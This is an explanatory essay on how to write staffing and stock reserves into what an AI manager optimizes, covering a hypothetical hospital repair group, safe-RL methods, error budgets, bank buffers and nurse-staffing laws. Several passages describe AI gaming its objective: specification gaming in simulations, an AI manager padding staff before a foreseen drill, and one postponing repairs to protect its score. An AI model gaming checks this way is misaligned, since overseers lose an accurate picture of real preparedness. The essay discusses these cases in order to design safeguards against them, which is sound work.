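People who keep their jobs can also lose skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterward. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole decline. But if it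 explains most of it, a clinic could keep all its doctors and still have less skill to fall back on when the software is down.

Companies can give people some practice by dividing the work between them and the AI. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an Alibaba experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Workers in one group supervised an AI system on the chats it could handle and dealt with the others themselves. This keeps people in practice on harder cases, but they do fewer of the routine ones that beginners usually learn from. The experiment lasted 17 days, which was too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. Alibaba gave the system to all workers the next day, so there was no comparison group for detecting a loss later.

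Training new staff also takes spare time. Gap managers said they usually had 8 to 12 hours to onboard a new employee, which was only enough to teach the basics, and that new staff sometimes marked down the wrong merchandise. At an event described in Stockholm School of Economics' *AI and resilience*, the adviser Linda Leopold warned that if AI takes over entry-level tasks, junior staff may have fewer chances to develop judgment.

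The harm from cutting trainee jobs can take years to appear. Suppose an elevator technician needs four years of training, and a hospital group stops hiring trainees because AI now diagnoses simple faults. For five years, the group saves a trainee's wages and the repairs go well. Then an experienced technician retires, and the group needs four years to train a replacement, unless it can hire one from a competitor that kept its trainees. If its competitors also stopped hiring trainees, there may be nobody to hire.

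### The case for AI labor as a reserve

AI can also increase an organization's spare capacity. In MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, Paul Cheek argues that companies fall behind when they insist on keeping a person in the loop for decisions that a machine could have made a day earlier. He limits this claim to decisions that might not need a person.

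Queueing theory supports part of this argument. Suppose a manager at the hospital group takes six minutes to approve each order for spare parts, orders arrive at random, and the manager is busy 95% of the time. The average order then waits nearly two hours. If AI approves the simpler half and the rest take the same time as before, the manager is busy 47.5% of the time and the average wait falls to about five minutes, which would immediately help a technician with a broken elevator.

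AI has created slack in this example, but the manager now looks idle for more than half the day. If the group fills that time with a second department's approvals, utilization returns to 95% and the wait to nearly two hours.

AI labor can also expand much faster than a human team. Suppose a company usually gets 1,000 customer inquiries a day, and a product recall raises that to 3,000. If one person can answer 50 a day, the company needs 40 more people to handle the extra 2,000. Keeping them ready at $200 a day each would cost $8,000 every day. At one vendor's price of $0.99 an inquiry, software could handle the extra inquiries for $1,980, and the company would pay nothing extra on normal days. For inquiries that AI can resolve, keeping most of those 40 people ready would be wasteful.

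AI can also help people do more. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery delivery company Instacart. AI guidance improved their productivity, service quality and flexibility, which is much like having extra staff. But who benefited depended heavily on workers' experience, so a company that replaced its experienced people might gain less from the same tool.

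These examples involve information or people who are already on the job. AI can diagnose a fault and order a motor within minutes, but someone still has to install the motor. If diagnosis wasn't the slow part, faster software adds little to the hospital's reserve.

### When many firms share one reserve

A company that relies on AI for extra capacity now depends on an outside provider for its reserve, much as a hospital that relies on temporary nurses depends on an agency. Leopold said at the Stockholm event that organizations are coming to depend on a few companies with leading AI models, and that most organizations don't yet plan for disruptions to them. Other participants noted that much of Europe's AI capacity runs on infrastructure owned by a few US companies.

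On October 20, 2025, a single failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted companies that had never bought anything from each other. An automated system left a blank in the address record that other computers used to find one of Amazon's databases in Virginia. The system couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. Services including Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and the AI search engine Perplexity went down that morning, and some disruption lasted about 15 hours.

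Suppose 20 companies each have a reserve that is unavailable on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, on a typical bad day one company is without its reserve and the other 19 could help. If all 20 use the same provider, each reserve still fails on 1% of days, but they all fail on the same days, and the companies would then compete for the same temporary staff. An outage may also increase demand while the reserve is unavailable. If a shop's website and its AI support agent run on the same cloud service, an outage there brings in complaints when the agent can't answer them.

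A sudden rise in demand could cause a similar problem without any technical fault. The company with the recall can add AI labor within minutes only if its provider has spare computers. If a storm or a pandemic sends thousands of companies to the same provider at once, the provider may have to ration computer time. Using a second provider would help with some failures if it doesn't rent its computers from the same cloud company as the first.

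Many people in a human reserve can also be unavailable at once, as when COVID kept staff at many hospitals and railroads at home. Companies therefore have reason to keep both human and AI reserves, since AI doesn't catch viruses and people can often work without a cloud service. If AI is unavailable on 1% of days and the human reserve on 2%, and the causes are unrelated, both will be unavailable on one day in 5,000, or about once in 14 years. With AI alone, the company would have no reserve on three or four days every year. The human reserve only helps if those people still know how to do the work.

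## How can buffers be written into what an AI manager optimizes?

A company that keeps trained people in case its AI fails must pay them even when the AI works. An AI manager told to cut costs would let them go unless its objective assigned value to keeping them or a rule protected them.

### Pricing shortages and slow recovery

The simplest change is to include the cost of running out in what the software optimizes. The repair team's software kept the right amount of spare capacity when it was given the true cost of waiting, but half as much when it was given a quarter of that cost. Someone only has to set the cost of a shortage, and the software works out the size of the buffer and adjusts it when wages or demand change. It also drops any buffer that costs more than it saves.

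A single price for each broken elevator can undervalue a disaster, though. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a flood that breaks 40 elevators at once. A team with spare capacity for s jobs a day needs 40/s days to clear the extra work. On average, 20 extra elevators are out during that time, so the flood adds 800/s elevator-days of outage. At the usual $50 per elevator-day, this adds so little to the expected cost that the best spare capacity is still about 2 jobs a day.

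But with 40 elevators broken, the hospitals might have to cancel operations and send patients elsewhere. If each elevator-day after a flood really costs $1,000, the expected loss is about $110/s a day. Adding it to the ordinary cost of waiting, $400/s, gives

s = √((400 + 110) / 100) ≈ 2.26

Pricing the recovery properly therefore adds about $26 a day of capacity. The change is small, but the software would not make it unless someone had thought about floods and priced them separately.

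In the Texas electricity market, the grid operator, ERCOT, adds a payment to the price of electricity when spare generating capacity runs low, and the payment grows as the reserve shrinks. This rewards companies for having power plants ready. Potomac Economics (2026), which monitors the market, reports that the payment averaged only $0.02 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the lowest since the system began. A redesign in December 2025 replaced the original price curve with several new ones, and shortage payments have been minimal since then. The low payments suggest that reserves were rarely short, so they provide little evidence of how well the pricing would work in a crisis.

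Putting a price on shortages also lets the software run out whenever that is cheaper than keeping a buffer. This is sensible for elevator motors, but for an operating theater's only elevator, the hospitals may prefer a rule that the software must follow regardless of cost.

### Setting a floor

A floor is a minimum that the software must meet regardless of the result of its cost calculation. If the repair team had to keep spare capacity for at least 2 jobs a day, a price of $12.50 or even zero would have done no harm.

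Power grids have long worked this way. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, a reliability rule for North American grid operators, requires a reserve at least as large as the "most severe single contingency", the largest loss of power that one failure could cause. If the biggest plant supplies 1,000 megawatts, the operator needs at least 1,000 megawatts in reserve. The operator must also review every year how it determines that figure.

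The floor can also depend on the size of the system. WECC, the reliability organization for the western grid, requires reserves equal to the worst single loss or to 3% of customers' demand plus 3% of generation, whichever is larger. If an area uses and generates 20,000 megawatts and its biggest plant supplies 1,000, the percentages add up to 1,200, so the operator would need 200 megawatts more than the plant supplies.

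These rules allow operators to use the reserve. NERC tells them to draw on it after a large loss and then restore it within a set period, and WECC waives its minimum for the first 60 minutes. A staffing floor needs a similar exception. If the software must keep a technician idle at all times, it can't send that technician out even during a flood, when the hospitals need the buffer they're paying for.

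A reserve sized for one failure may not cover two. NERC excuses an operator from its normal recovery requirement when several failures in quick succession add up to more than the worst single failure. When FERC, the US energy regulator, approved an earlier version of the rule in January 2017, it ordered NERC to study the risk from these larger losses.

A floor can also be too high. In August 2025, the independent monitor of the Texas electricity market objected to ERCOT's reserve plan for 2026. IMM (2025) estimated that a standard based on the probability of a shortage would require about 3.6 gigawatts of reserves on average, while ERCOT planned to buy 8.3. According to the monitor, more than 3 gigawatts of that would not improve reliability. It would also hold down shortage prices, which gives investors less reason to build new plants. A high floor can therefore lower the prices meant to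 protect the same buffer, unless the operator raises the price curve too.

### Limiting the chance of a shortage

An organization can limit how often it falls short and size the buffer to meet that limit, rather than setting the size directly. Suppose the hospital group allows no more than 5% of repairs to take longer than a day. In the simple queueing model, the chance that a repair takes longer than a day is e^(−s), where s is spare capacity in jobs a day, so the team needs spare capacity for 3 jobs a day. With 2, about 14% of repairs would take too long. A 1% limit would require 4.6, which costs another $160 a day.

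This kind of limit adapts better than a fixed floor. If the technicians' work became more regular, the software could meet the same limit with less spare capacity. But a repair that takes 25 hours counts the same under the limit as one that takes a month. Software that chose the order of jobs could meet the limit by leaving the hardest 5% of repairs until last, even if those elevators stayed broken for weeks.

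### Planning for the worst weeks

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of bad outcomes. At the 5% level, it is the average cost of the worst 5% of weeks.

Suppose the hospital group is choosing between four technicians and five. The costs in this table include wages and the harm from broken elevators.

| | Four technicians | Five technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in each ordinary week (95% of weeks) | $8,000 | $10,000 |
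| Cost in each bad week (5% of weeks) | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Average cost | $9,600 | $10,100 |
| CVaR (average of the worst 5%) | $40,000 | $12,000 |

Software that minimizes the average cost chooses four technicians, but it chooses five if it minimizes CVaR instead. The fifth technician serves as insurance, at a net cost of $500 a week, or $26,000 a year. Five technicians is still the slightly better choice when the software gives 98% of the weight to the average and 2% to CVaR.

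Four technicians are still the better choice if the $40,000 includes all the harm and the group can easily afford a few such weeks a year, because four cost less in the long run. CVaR is more useful to an organization that might not survive a bad week or that suspects it has underestimated the harm.

CVaR can also serve as a limit. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learned policies that maximize reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate safety cost below a set level. With a limit of $20,000, the hospital group's software would pick the cheapest plan that met it. That might be a fifth technician, or four technicians and an agreement with a neighboring hospital. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes similar limits for inventory, with stockouts as the event to avoid, though it treats finance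 as the main field for CVaR.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 5%. If the bad week comes only once in 500 weeks, or about once in ten years, the worst 5% of weeks are almost all ordinary ones. CVaR is then $9,280 with four technicians and $10,080 with five, so the software goes back to choosing four. The group could look at the worst 0.2% instead, but five years of weekly records contain, on average, only half a week in that range, compared with 13 weeks in the worst 5%.

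### When caution reduces the buffer

Someone also has to define what counts as a loss, and a natural definition can remove the buffer. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, study a seller who wants to avoid weeks with very low profit. The seller's best order meets all demand with probability

(share of worst weeks considered) × shortage cost / (shortage cost + holding cost)

If the elevator-motor supplier's $90 shortage cost is the profit on each motor sold, the usual rule is to stock enough to meet all demand in 90% of weeks, which takes 126 motors. If the supplier looks only at the worst 5% of weeks, the formula lowers that target to 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5% of weeks. The supplier should then stock 66 motors and run out more than 95% of the time.

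The formula gives this answer because profits are lowest in weeks when few customers want a motor and the supplier is left with unsold stock. A week in which the supplier sells all 66 motors and turns away 40 customers is still fairly profitable, so it doesn't count as a bad week.

If the supplier defines loss as the cost of shortages plus the cost of leftovers, the same 5% criterion gives 143 motors, 17 more than the usual rule. Besbes and Rieger note that the two definitions of loss lead to the same order when the goal is the best average, but can lead to different orders when the goal is CVaR. An instruction to "be cautious" could therefore raise the stock from 126 motors to 143 or cut it to 66, depending on which definition is written into the software, where few managers would ever read it.

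A cautious rule is also harder to learn from data. Besbes and Rieger's measure of risk includes bad luck in both the records used to choose an order and the demand that follows. By that measure, halving a learned cautious rule's largest possible shortfall takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for a rule that aims for the best average.

The usual method picks the order that would have done best in the past. It may never close the gap, because small changes in the records can change its order sharply. In one case, a shortage cost nine times as much as a leftover, as it does for the motor supplier. Even with 10,000 past observations, which would be over 190 years of weekly records, the usual method had a worse guarantee than ignoring the data and always ordering the maximum possible demand. A rule that averaged several past demand levels had a much better guarantee, though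 it didn't beat the usual method for every pattern of demand.

Simulations of cautious stock policies show modest gains so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) trained an agent to manage stock over ten periods with occasional spikes in demand. When the agent based its decisions on the worst 5% of outcomes, the average of those outcomes improved from −57.5 to −55.3, or about 4%. The same network can aim for the best average result or act cautiously without retraining, so a firm could make it more cautious before a storm.

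### Protecting against a range of bad cases

Robust optimization doesn't use probabilities, so it helps when nobody has a believable estimate of how likely a disaster is. Someone specifies a range for each uncertain quantity, and the software finds the cheapest plan that works anywhere within those ranges. But preparing for everything to go wrong at once is very expensive.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in their 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*. The user chooses a number, Γ (gamma), and the plan must still work if up to Γ of the uncertain quantities take their worst values at the same time.

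Suppose the repair team serves 20 hospitals. Each has 4 breakdowns a week on average and never more than 8. One technician can do 20 jobs a week and costs $2,000.

| Hospitals having their worst week together (Γ) | Jobs to prepare for | Technicians | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 4 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 120 | 6 | $12,000 |
| 20 | 160 | 8 | $16,000 |

The price of robustness is each row's extra cost over the first row. Full protection doubles the wage bill, while protection against five bad weeks at once raises it by a quarter.

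Bertsimas and Sim also showed that a moderate Γ often protects against more than it is guaranteed to, because many independent quantities are unlikely to be bad at the same time. If n quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their averages, the chance that the plan falls short is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With 20 hospitals and Γ at 10, that is about 8%. But a heat wave could strain the elevators in all 20 hospitals, and the 8% limit would no longer hold. If the range stops at 8 breakdowns per hospital, the plan also doesn't protect against a flood that causes 15 at one hospital.

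### Making the software optimize less

All these methods require someone to describe the danger in some form. AI safety researchers have looked for ways to limit damage that nobody described, mostly by restraining the optimization.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is one such design. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, where Taylor worked, the quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few percent. The actions come from a base distribution, such as the things a human manager might plausibly do.

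Suppose the hospital group has 1,000 staffing plans of the sort its managers normally write, and the ten with the lowest cost per job leave no spare capacity. Software that looks for the lowest cost always picks one of those ten. A quantilizer that chooses at random from the best 10% of plans has a 10% chance of picking one of them, compared with 1% for a random choice from all 1,000. This illustrates Taylor's general guarantee that the expected harm from a quantilizer using the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm from choosing at random from the base distribution.

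The protection weakens if the software chooses repeatedly. If it draws a new plan every week, it has a 65% chance of drawing at least one of the ten dangerous plans within ten weeks. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and much of an AI manager's work is repeated.

Another difficulty is finding a base distribution that can be trusted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe, but then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A distribution of plans written by railroad managers in the years when they were cutting crews would contain many bad plans, so choosing from it at random would be less safe.

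Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that fully optimized it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimization in all three games, but they clearly beat imitating the human players in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. For a hospital group whose human planners already keep sensible buffers, imitating those planners might work about as well as quantilizing.

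Researchers disagree about whether quantilizers are practical. Cross and colleagues see their results on dangerous goals as a reason to limit optimization, for example with quantilizers. The Alignment Forum calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That objection seems weaker for staffing plans if the best tenth of them have nearly the same measured cost.

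The DeepMind paper also discusses limiting how far ahead an AI system plans, which makes it harder for the system to develop elaborate schemes. This limit could also lead the system to cut buffers. Cutting a technician saves money this week but lengthens the queue over the following months, so a system that plans only a week ahead would count the savings but little of the delay. In one version of the method, a person approves or rejects each step and could take the later delays into account.

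### Charging for lost options

An AI manager could also pay a penalty for reducing what the organization is able to do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops a method of this kind called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it loses points when an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

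score = reward − λ × average change in ability to achieve the extra goals

The weight λ (lambda) determines how cautious the agent is. For the repair team, the extra goals might be finishing 95 repairs in a week and clearing 40 flooded elevators in a month. Dismissing a technician or selling the spare motors would make both goals harder to reach. Nobody would have to list every resource that might help in an emergency.

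The method treats the organization's present abilities as the right ones, so it would penalize cutting technicians even from a group that has too many. It also penalizes increases in ability, because its purpose is to stop AI agents from accumulating power, so it would penalize hiring technicians for a group that has too few. The tests used small grid worlds and environments based on Conway's Game of Life, which are very different from a hospital's maintenance department.

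### Holding things constant and changing the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for incomplete goals. In the first, the machine may not change any attribute that its goal leaves out. Any increase in the score then benefits the owner, provided the score values the included attributes correctly. The software could lower the cost per job by planning better routes, but not by reducing spare capacity. This is difficult because the software would have to leave many things unchanged, some of them unknown.

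The second remedy is to update the goal regularly. At each review, the owner asks which attributes would benefit most from another unit of resources and puts those into the goal. Suppose a repair team starts with spare capacity for 4 jobs a day. At that level, cutting capacity by one job a day saves $100 and initially adds waiting costs at a rate of $25, so the owner tells the software to save money. When spare capacity reaches 2, the rate has risen to $100, which equals the saving, and the cutting should stop. At 1, the rate would be $400.

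Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach improves the owner's situation if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough that each review comes before it has gone too far. A machine that cut spare capacity from 4 to 0.5 between two reviews would pass the best point without anyone noticing. Limiting the size of each cut would prevent this, but the group also has to wait long enough between cuts for their effect to appear in the queue.

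Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. At each step, the goal covers only the attributes where resources do the most and the least good, and everything else stays constant. The combination requires the assumptions behind both remedies, and the researchers acknowledge that each is hard to achieve in practice.

Businesses already do a rough version of the second remedy when they adjust and retrain a learned policy, as Alibaba plans to do with its ordering policy.

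### Telling an agent to keep a reserve

A manager could simply tell an LLM agent to "keep enough stock for emergencies", but there is little direct evidence on whether this works. The beer game and typhoon experiments didn't compare otherwise identical agents with and without such an instruction. Anthropic's instructions for its shop set no minimum stock, so that trial doesn't answer the question either.

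The indirect evidence suggests that words can prompt an agent to build a buffer, but the agent may get the size wrong. Most of the models in the typhoon experiment ordered far too much after the warning, and GPT-4 barely responded to prices in the newsvendor problem. An agent told to keep "enough" might therefore keep far too large a buffer or put it in the wrong place.

A numerical rule such as "Keep at least 26 motors above expected demand" leaves less to interpretation, and ordinary software can reject any order that breaks it. The language model could still help by collecting the manager's estimate of how bad a shortage would be and passing it to an optimizer. It could also detect when the number no longer makes sense, such as after a supplier closes. I would trust this arrangement more than an instruction alone, although a fixed limit, like the spending caps in the beer game, can also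 block an order that a company needs.

### When the floor becomes the target

Someone still has to name the buffer, or the harm it prevents, and decide how much protection to provide. Even an option-preserving penalty needs a list of extra goals, and a quantilizer needs examples of acceptable plans. An organization that has never thought about floods is unlikely to account for them in any of these.

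A floor can also become a target for a cost-cutting system. If the hospital group requires spare capacity for at least 2 jobs a day, the software will probably cut every team to exactly 2, including a team that had 4 because its elevators are old and its nearest supplier is far away. The group could then have less total spare capacity than it had before the rule.

The software may also meet the rule in the cheapest way. If the rule is one spare technician on each shift, the cheapest is a new trainee, who can't repair the theater elevator alone. If the group requires a qualified technician, the software might save money on spare motors instead, and the technician couldn't fix the elevator without one.

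## Who should control the buffers, and how can they be tested?

The hospital group can't write a rule against every harmful way of saving money, so it also needs people who can refuse a cut, and a way to test whether the remaining buffers would work.

### Who may use a reserve, and who may remove it

Using a reserve and removing it should need different permissions. In a flood, the software should be able to send out the spare technician at once, because waiting for a signature would waste the time the reserve is meant to save. Dismissing that technician is rarely urgent, so a person can review that decision first.

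Using a reserve can amount to cutting it if nobody refills it. Suppose the group keeps 20 spare motors for emergencies, and the software may use them without approval. If it takes two a month and doesn't reorder, the reserve is gone in ten months, although nobody approved a cut. A deadline for refilling, like the one for power grids, would prevent this, as long as it isn't so short that the group has to buy motors during a shortage.

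Software companies already have written policies on who acts as a safety margin runs down. In one that Google Cloud describes, an automated alert first goes to the engineers responsible for reliability, who call in the developers if they need help. If a service uses up its 30-day allowance for errors and nobody has found the cause, the engineers block new releases. The hospital group could let its software handle ordinary use of the reserve, alert the head of maintenance when half of it is gone, and suspend all staff cuts when it is empty.

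Nobody whose bonus depends on savings should approve permanent cuts. The surgeons who need the elevators would protect the reserve better, but they don't pay for the technicians and might keep too many. Somebody senior to both sides has to settle their disputes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives that job to the chief technology officer and sets a date for reviewing the policy.

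### Slower approval for cuts that are hard to undo

People can't review every decision at the scale of Alibaba's ordering system, so they should concentrate on those that would take longest to reverse.

Suppose cutting a technician saves $2,000 a week, but there is a 20% chance that the team needs that person, in which case the cut causes $7,000 of harm a week. It takes 13 weeks to find out and another 52 to hire and train a replacement. Instead of dismissing the technician, the group could assign them to other work for 13 weeks and see how the team copes. This costs up to $26,000 in wages. If the team needs the technician, the trial avoids a net loss of $5,000 a week for 52 weeks, or $260,000. At a 20% chance, the expected saving is $52,000, twice the trial's maximum cost.

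If the software cut spare motors instead, with the same savings and risks, the group could correct a mistake in four weeks. A trial would then avoid an expected loss of only $4,000, so the software might as well make the cut immediately.

Closing a workshop or ending a supplier's contract can be hard to reverse, like dismissing a technician, because the landlord may find another tenant and the supplier may promise its capacity to another customer. The approval rule should also cover jobs that the software leaves unfilled when people quit. Otherwise the software could shrink the team from five to three without dismissing anyone.

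A 13-week trial probably won't include a flood, so the group also needs a way to judge reserves against events that haven't happened.

### Comparing survival time with recovery time

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes two measures that don't require estimating the chance of a disaster. Time to recover is how long a supplier or factory would need to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is how long the rest of the system could continue without any loss of performance while that site was down. If the time to survive is shorter than the time to recover, the organization will run short before the site recovers.

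The table shows how this might look for the hospital group's spare parts. Time to survive is simply the stock divided by weekly use.

| Part | In stock | Used each week | Time to survive | Supplier's time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door motors | 40 | 10 | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Door sensors | 10 | 5 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Control boards | 52 | 2 | 26 weeks | 6 weeks |

If the sensor supplier's factory burned down, the group would be without sensors for six weeks. Thirty more sensors would close the gap and cost $600, at $20 each. Twelve control boards would cover the six weeks that the board supplier needs, so the other 40 may be waste.

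Suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they could recover. If the motor supplier needed five weeks instead of three, the group would run out of motors, so that estimate is worth checking. The control board supplier's estimate could be wrong by a factor of four without causing a shortage.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues built a much larger version for Ford. In 2011, floods in Thailand had hit a supplier's supplier, and Ford had stopped worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. The model shuts down one site at a time, for as long as that site would take to recover, and finds the response that loses the least production or profit, such as moving stock between plants or using another supplier. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all their direct suppliers' sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the time they finished.

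In one analysis of 4,534 Ford supplier sites, 2,773 could shut down without affecting vehicle production, while a shutdown at 408 others would have a very high impact. The amount Ford spent at a site was a poor guide to the damage its loss would do. For example, one of the risks was a cheap sensor that purchasing staff had largely overlooked. The analysis also found that Ford had been closely monitoring more than 400 sites that posed hardly any risk.

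An AI manager could calculate both times before each proposed cut and show them to the person who approves the cut. But Gilmore points out that comparing the times gives little guidance on how much to spend. Closing a six-week gap costs $600 for sensors but might cost millions for a second factory. Someone would also still have to judge how likely the disruption is.

### Causing failures on purpose

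A calculation can show that a reserve exists, but the spare sensors may not fit the newer elevators. Software companies look for problems like this by deliberately causing failures. Netflix, for example, built a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are there to fix whatever breaks.

Google plans outages of Chubby, an internal service that many of its systems use to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to build systems that couldn't work without it. As Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes, if Chubby has had no serious failure in a quarter, engineers take it down themselves. This exposes those dependencies while the outage is short and under their control.

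The hospital group could switch off its scheduling software for a morning and have people assign the repairs. This would show whether anyone still knows how and give them some practice. The group could also send one technician home for a week without warning the rest of the team. If the AI manager can see the date of a drill in advance, it may schedule extra staff, which would make the group look better prepared than it would be in a real emergency.

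Drills cost money and can do harm. A website can lose one server among thousands without most users noticing, but a hospital shouldn't stop the elevator to an operating theater during surgery. Discussion exercises are safer. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* mentions the company's "Wheel of Misfortune", in which engineers talk through how they would handle an outage. Such exercises can reveal that nobody has the supplier's emergency number, but not that the spare sensors don't fit.

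### Error budgets

Google judges product developers largely on how quickly they release new features, and reliability engineers on how well the service keeps working. Each new release can break something, so the two groups have reason to argue. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how an error budget resolves these disputes by setting in advance how much failure is acceptable.

Suppose a service should answer 99.9% of requests successfully and receives a million requests in four weeks. Its error budget is then 1,000 failed requests. Under Thurgood's policy, developers can keep releasing new versions as long as the service stays within the budget. Once it exceeds the budget, they can release only security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the root cause.

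Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a service that does much better than its target could have put some of that effort into new features. The budget therefore also discourages waste, but it depends on the reliability engineers having real authority to stop a release.

The hospital group could apply the same rule to cuts. If it allows 5% of repairs to take longer than a day, a team with 8 jobs a day has a budget of 36 late repairs in a 90-day quarter. With spare capacity for 4 jobs a day, the team would have about 13 late repairs, so the software could try a cut. With spare capacity for 2, the team would have about 97 and use up the budget in about five weeks, and the software would then have to stop cutting and add capacity.

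However, an error budget counts only failures that have happened. The repair team could stay within its budget for years even if one fire at its sensor supplier would cause a six-week shortage. The group would need the survival and recovery times to detect that risk.

### What banks did with mandatory buffers

Banks are the best-studied case of slack that regulators require. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after the bank paid its debts, and it absorbs losses on bad loans. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international rules known as Basel III added buffers on top of the minimum capital requirement. A bank may use its buffer in a downturn, but regulators then restrict its dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer.

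Suppose a bank has $12 of capital for every $100 of loans, and the rules set a minimum of 8% plus a buffer of 3%. The bank loses $2 on bad loans, which leaves $10 of capital for $98 of loans, or 10.2%. It is now using part of its buffer, as the rules intend, and can keep lending. But to get back to 11% without raising new capital, it would have to reduce its loans to about $91. If many banks do this at once, sound businesses lose their credit during a recession.

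The pandemic was the first test of these buffers in a US downturn. The Federal Reserve publicly encouraged banks to use them in March 2020, but Berrospide, Gupta and Seay report in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs* that no US bank did. Banks that started the pandemic only slightly above their buffers instead cut back on lending to small firms, while large public companies kept their credit. These banks' loan commitments to small firms grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than those of banks with more room. The small firms were also up to 11% more likely to lose the bank as a lender, although on average they were quite profitable and had moderate debts.

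The cautious banks cut credit more to firms whose credit lines expired at the peak of the pandemic than to similar firms whose lines expired later. Because the expiry dates had been set years earlier, this difference makes it less likely that the firms simply wanted fewer loans.

*Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern. Banks within 3 percentage points of their buffers lent 2.7 percentage points less than others, and firms that depended on them borrowed 5.3% less. When regulators lowered the requirements, the banks that benefited increased their lending by 3.1%.

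These results compare banks with one another, and the euro area's banking system as a whole still met the demand for credit. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* calls the pandemic evidence not very conclusive, partly because governments were supporting the economy in many other ways. But the US and European results point in the same direction, and the banks had believable reasons for caution. Shareholders dislike losing dividends, managers dislike losing bonuses, and a rating agency might downgrade a bank that uses its buffer.

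A reserve that nobody dares to use doesn't absorb shocks. It can even create waste, because a bank that is reluctant to use its required buffer may keep a second one on top to protect it. An AI manager could behave the same way. If the repair software loses points whenever its spare capacity falls below 2 jobs a day, it may postpone repairs after a flood to keep its score up, or keep enough capacity for 3 in normal times so that it never falls below 2.

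The penalty can't simply be removed, because a reserve with no penalty for use might be empty before the emergency. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) proposes a single buffer that regulators can lower in a crisis, to zero if necessary, and that banks can use without automatic limits on dividends. Banks might get several years to rebuild it, because having to refill it quickly also discourages them from using it. Critics quoted in *BoE's crisis lending plan hits buffers* find part of this plan appealing in theory but doubt that it will work. For the hospital group, the equivalent would be a named person who can declare an emergency, which suspends the penalty and starts a realistic schedule for refilling the reserve.

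### Minimum nurse staffing laws

Some governments set minimum staffing levels for hospitals. In 2016, Queensland, Australia, limited the average number of patients per nurse to four on day shifts in selected public hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others. For every one fewer patient per nurse, the chances of death and readmission were both 7% lower and stays were 3% shorter. A law that reduced the load by half a patient would therefore produce about half of that improvement.

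Hospitals often object that such laws are expensive. In Queensland, the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were double the cost of the extra nurses, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Boosting nurse numbers saves patients and hospitals, says study* (2021). Aiken, McHugh and colleagues disclose in *RN4CAST Australia* (2021) that Queensland's health department helped fund the research. The hospitals also weren't chosen at random.

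California's results were less encouraging. Its law took effect in 2004 and reduced the average nurse's load by almost one patient, according to *Impact of Nurse Staffing Mandates on Safety-Net Hospitals*. But *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) found that patients did no better in hospitals that had to hire nurses than in hospitals that already met the standard. Healthforce Center at UCSF's *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals* found no clear effect on the quality of care. It also found no link between the law and the later fall in hospitals' operating margins, which weakens the cost objection.

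It isn't clear why the two places differ. Hospitals may have paid for the nurses by cutting something that the law didn't cover, such as assistants or equipment. California's hospitals complained that a single standard ignored their different needs.

A minimum level of slack also needs enforcement. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of the larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*. Software that plans a hospital's shifts could make compliance easier to check if inspectors can see its records.

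### Competition from leaner rivals

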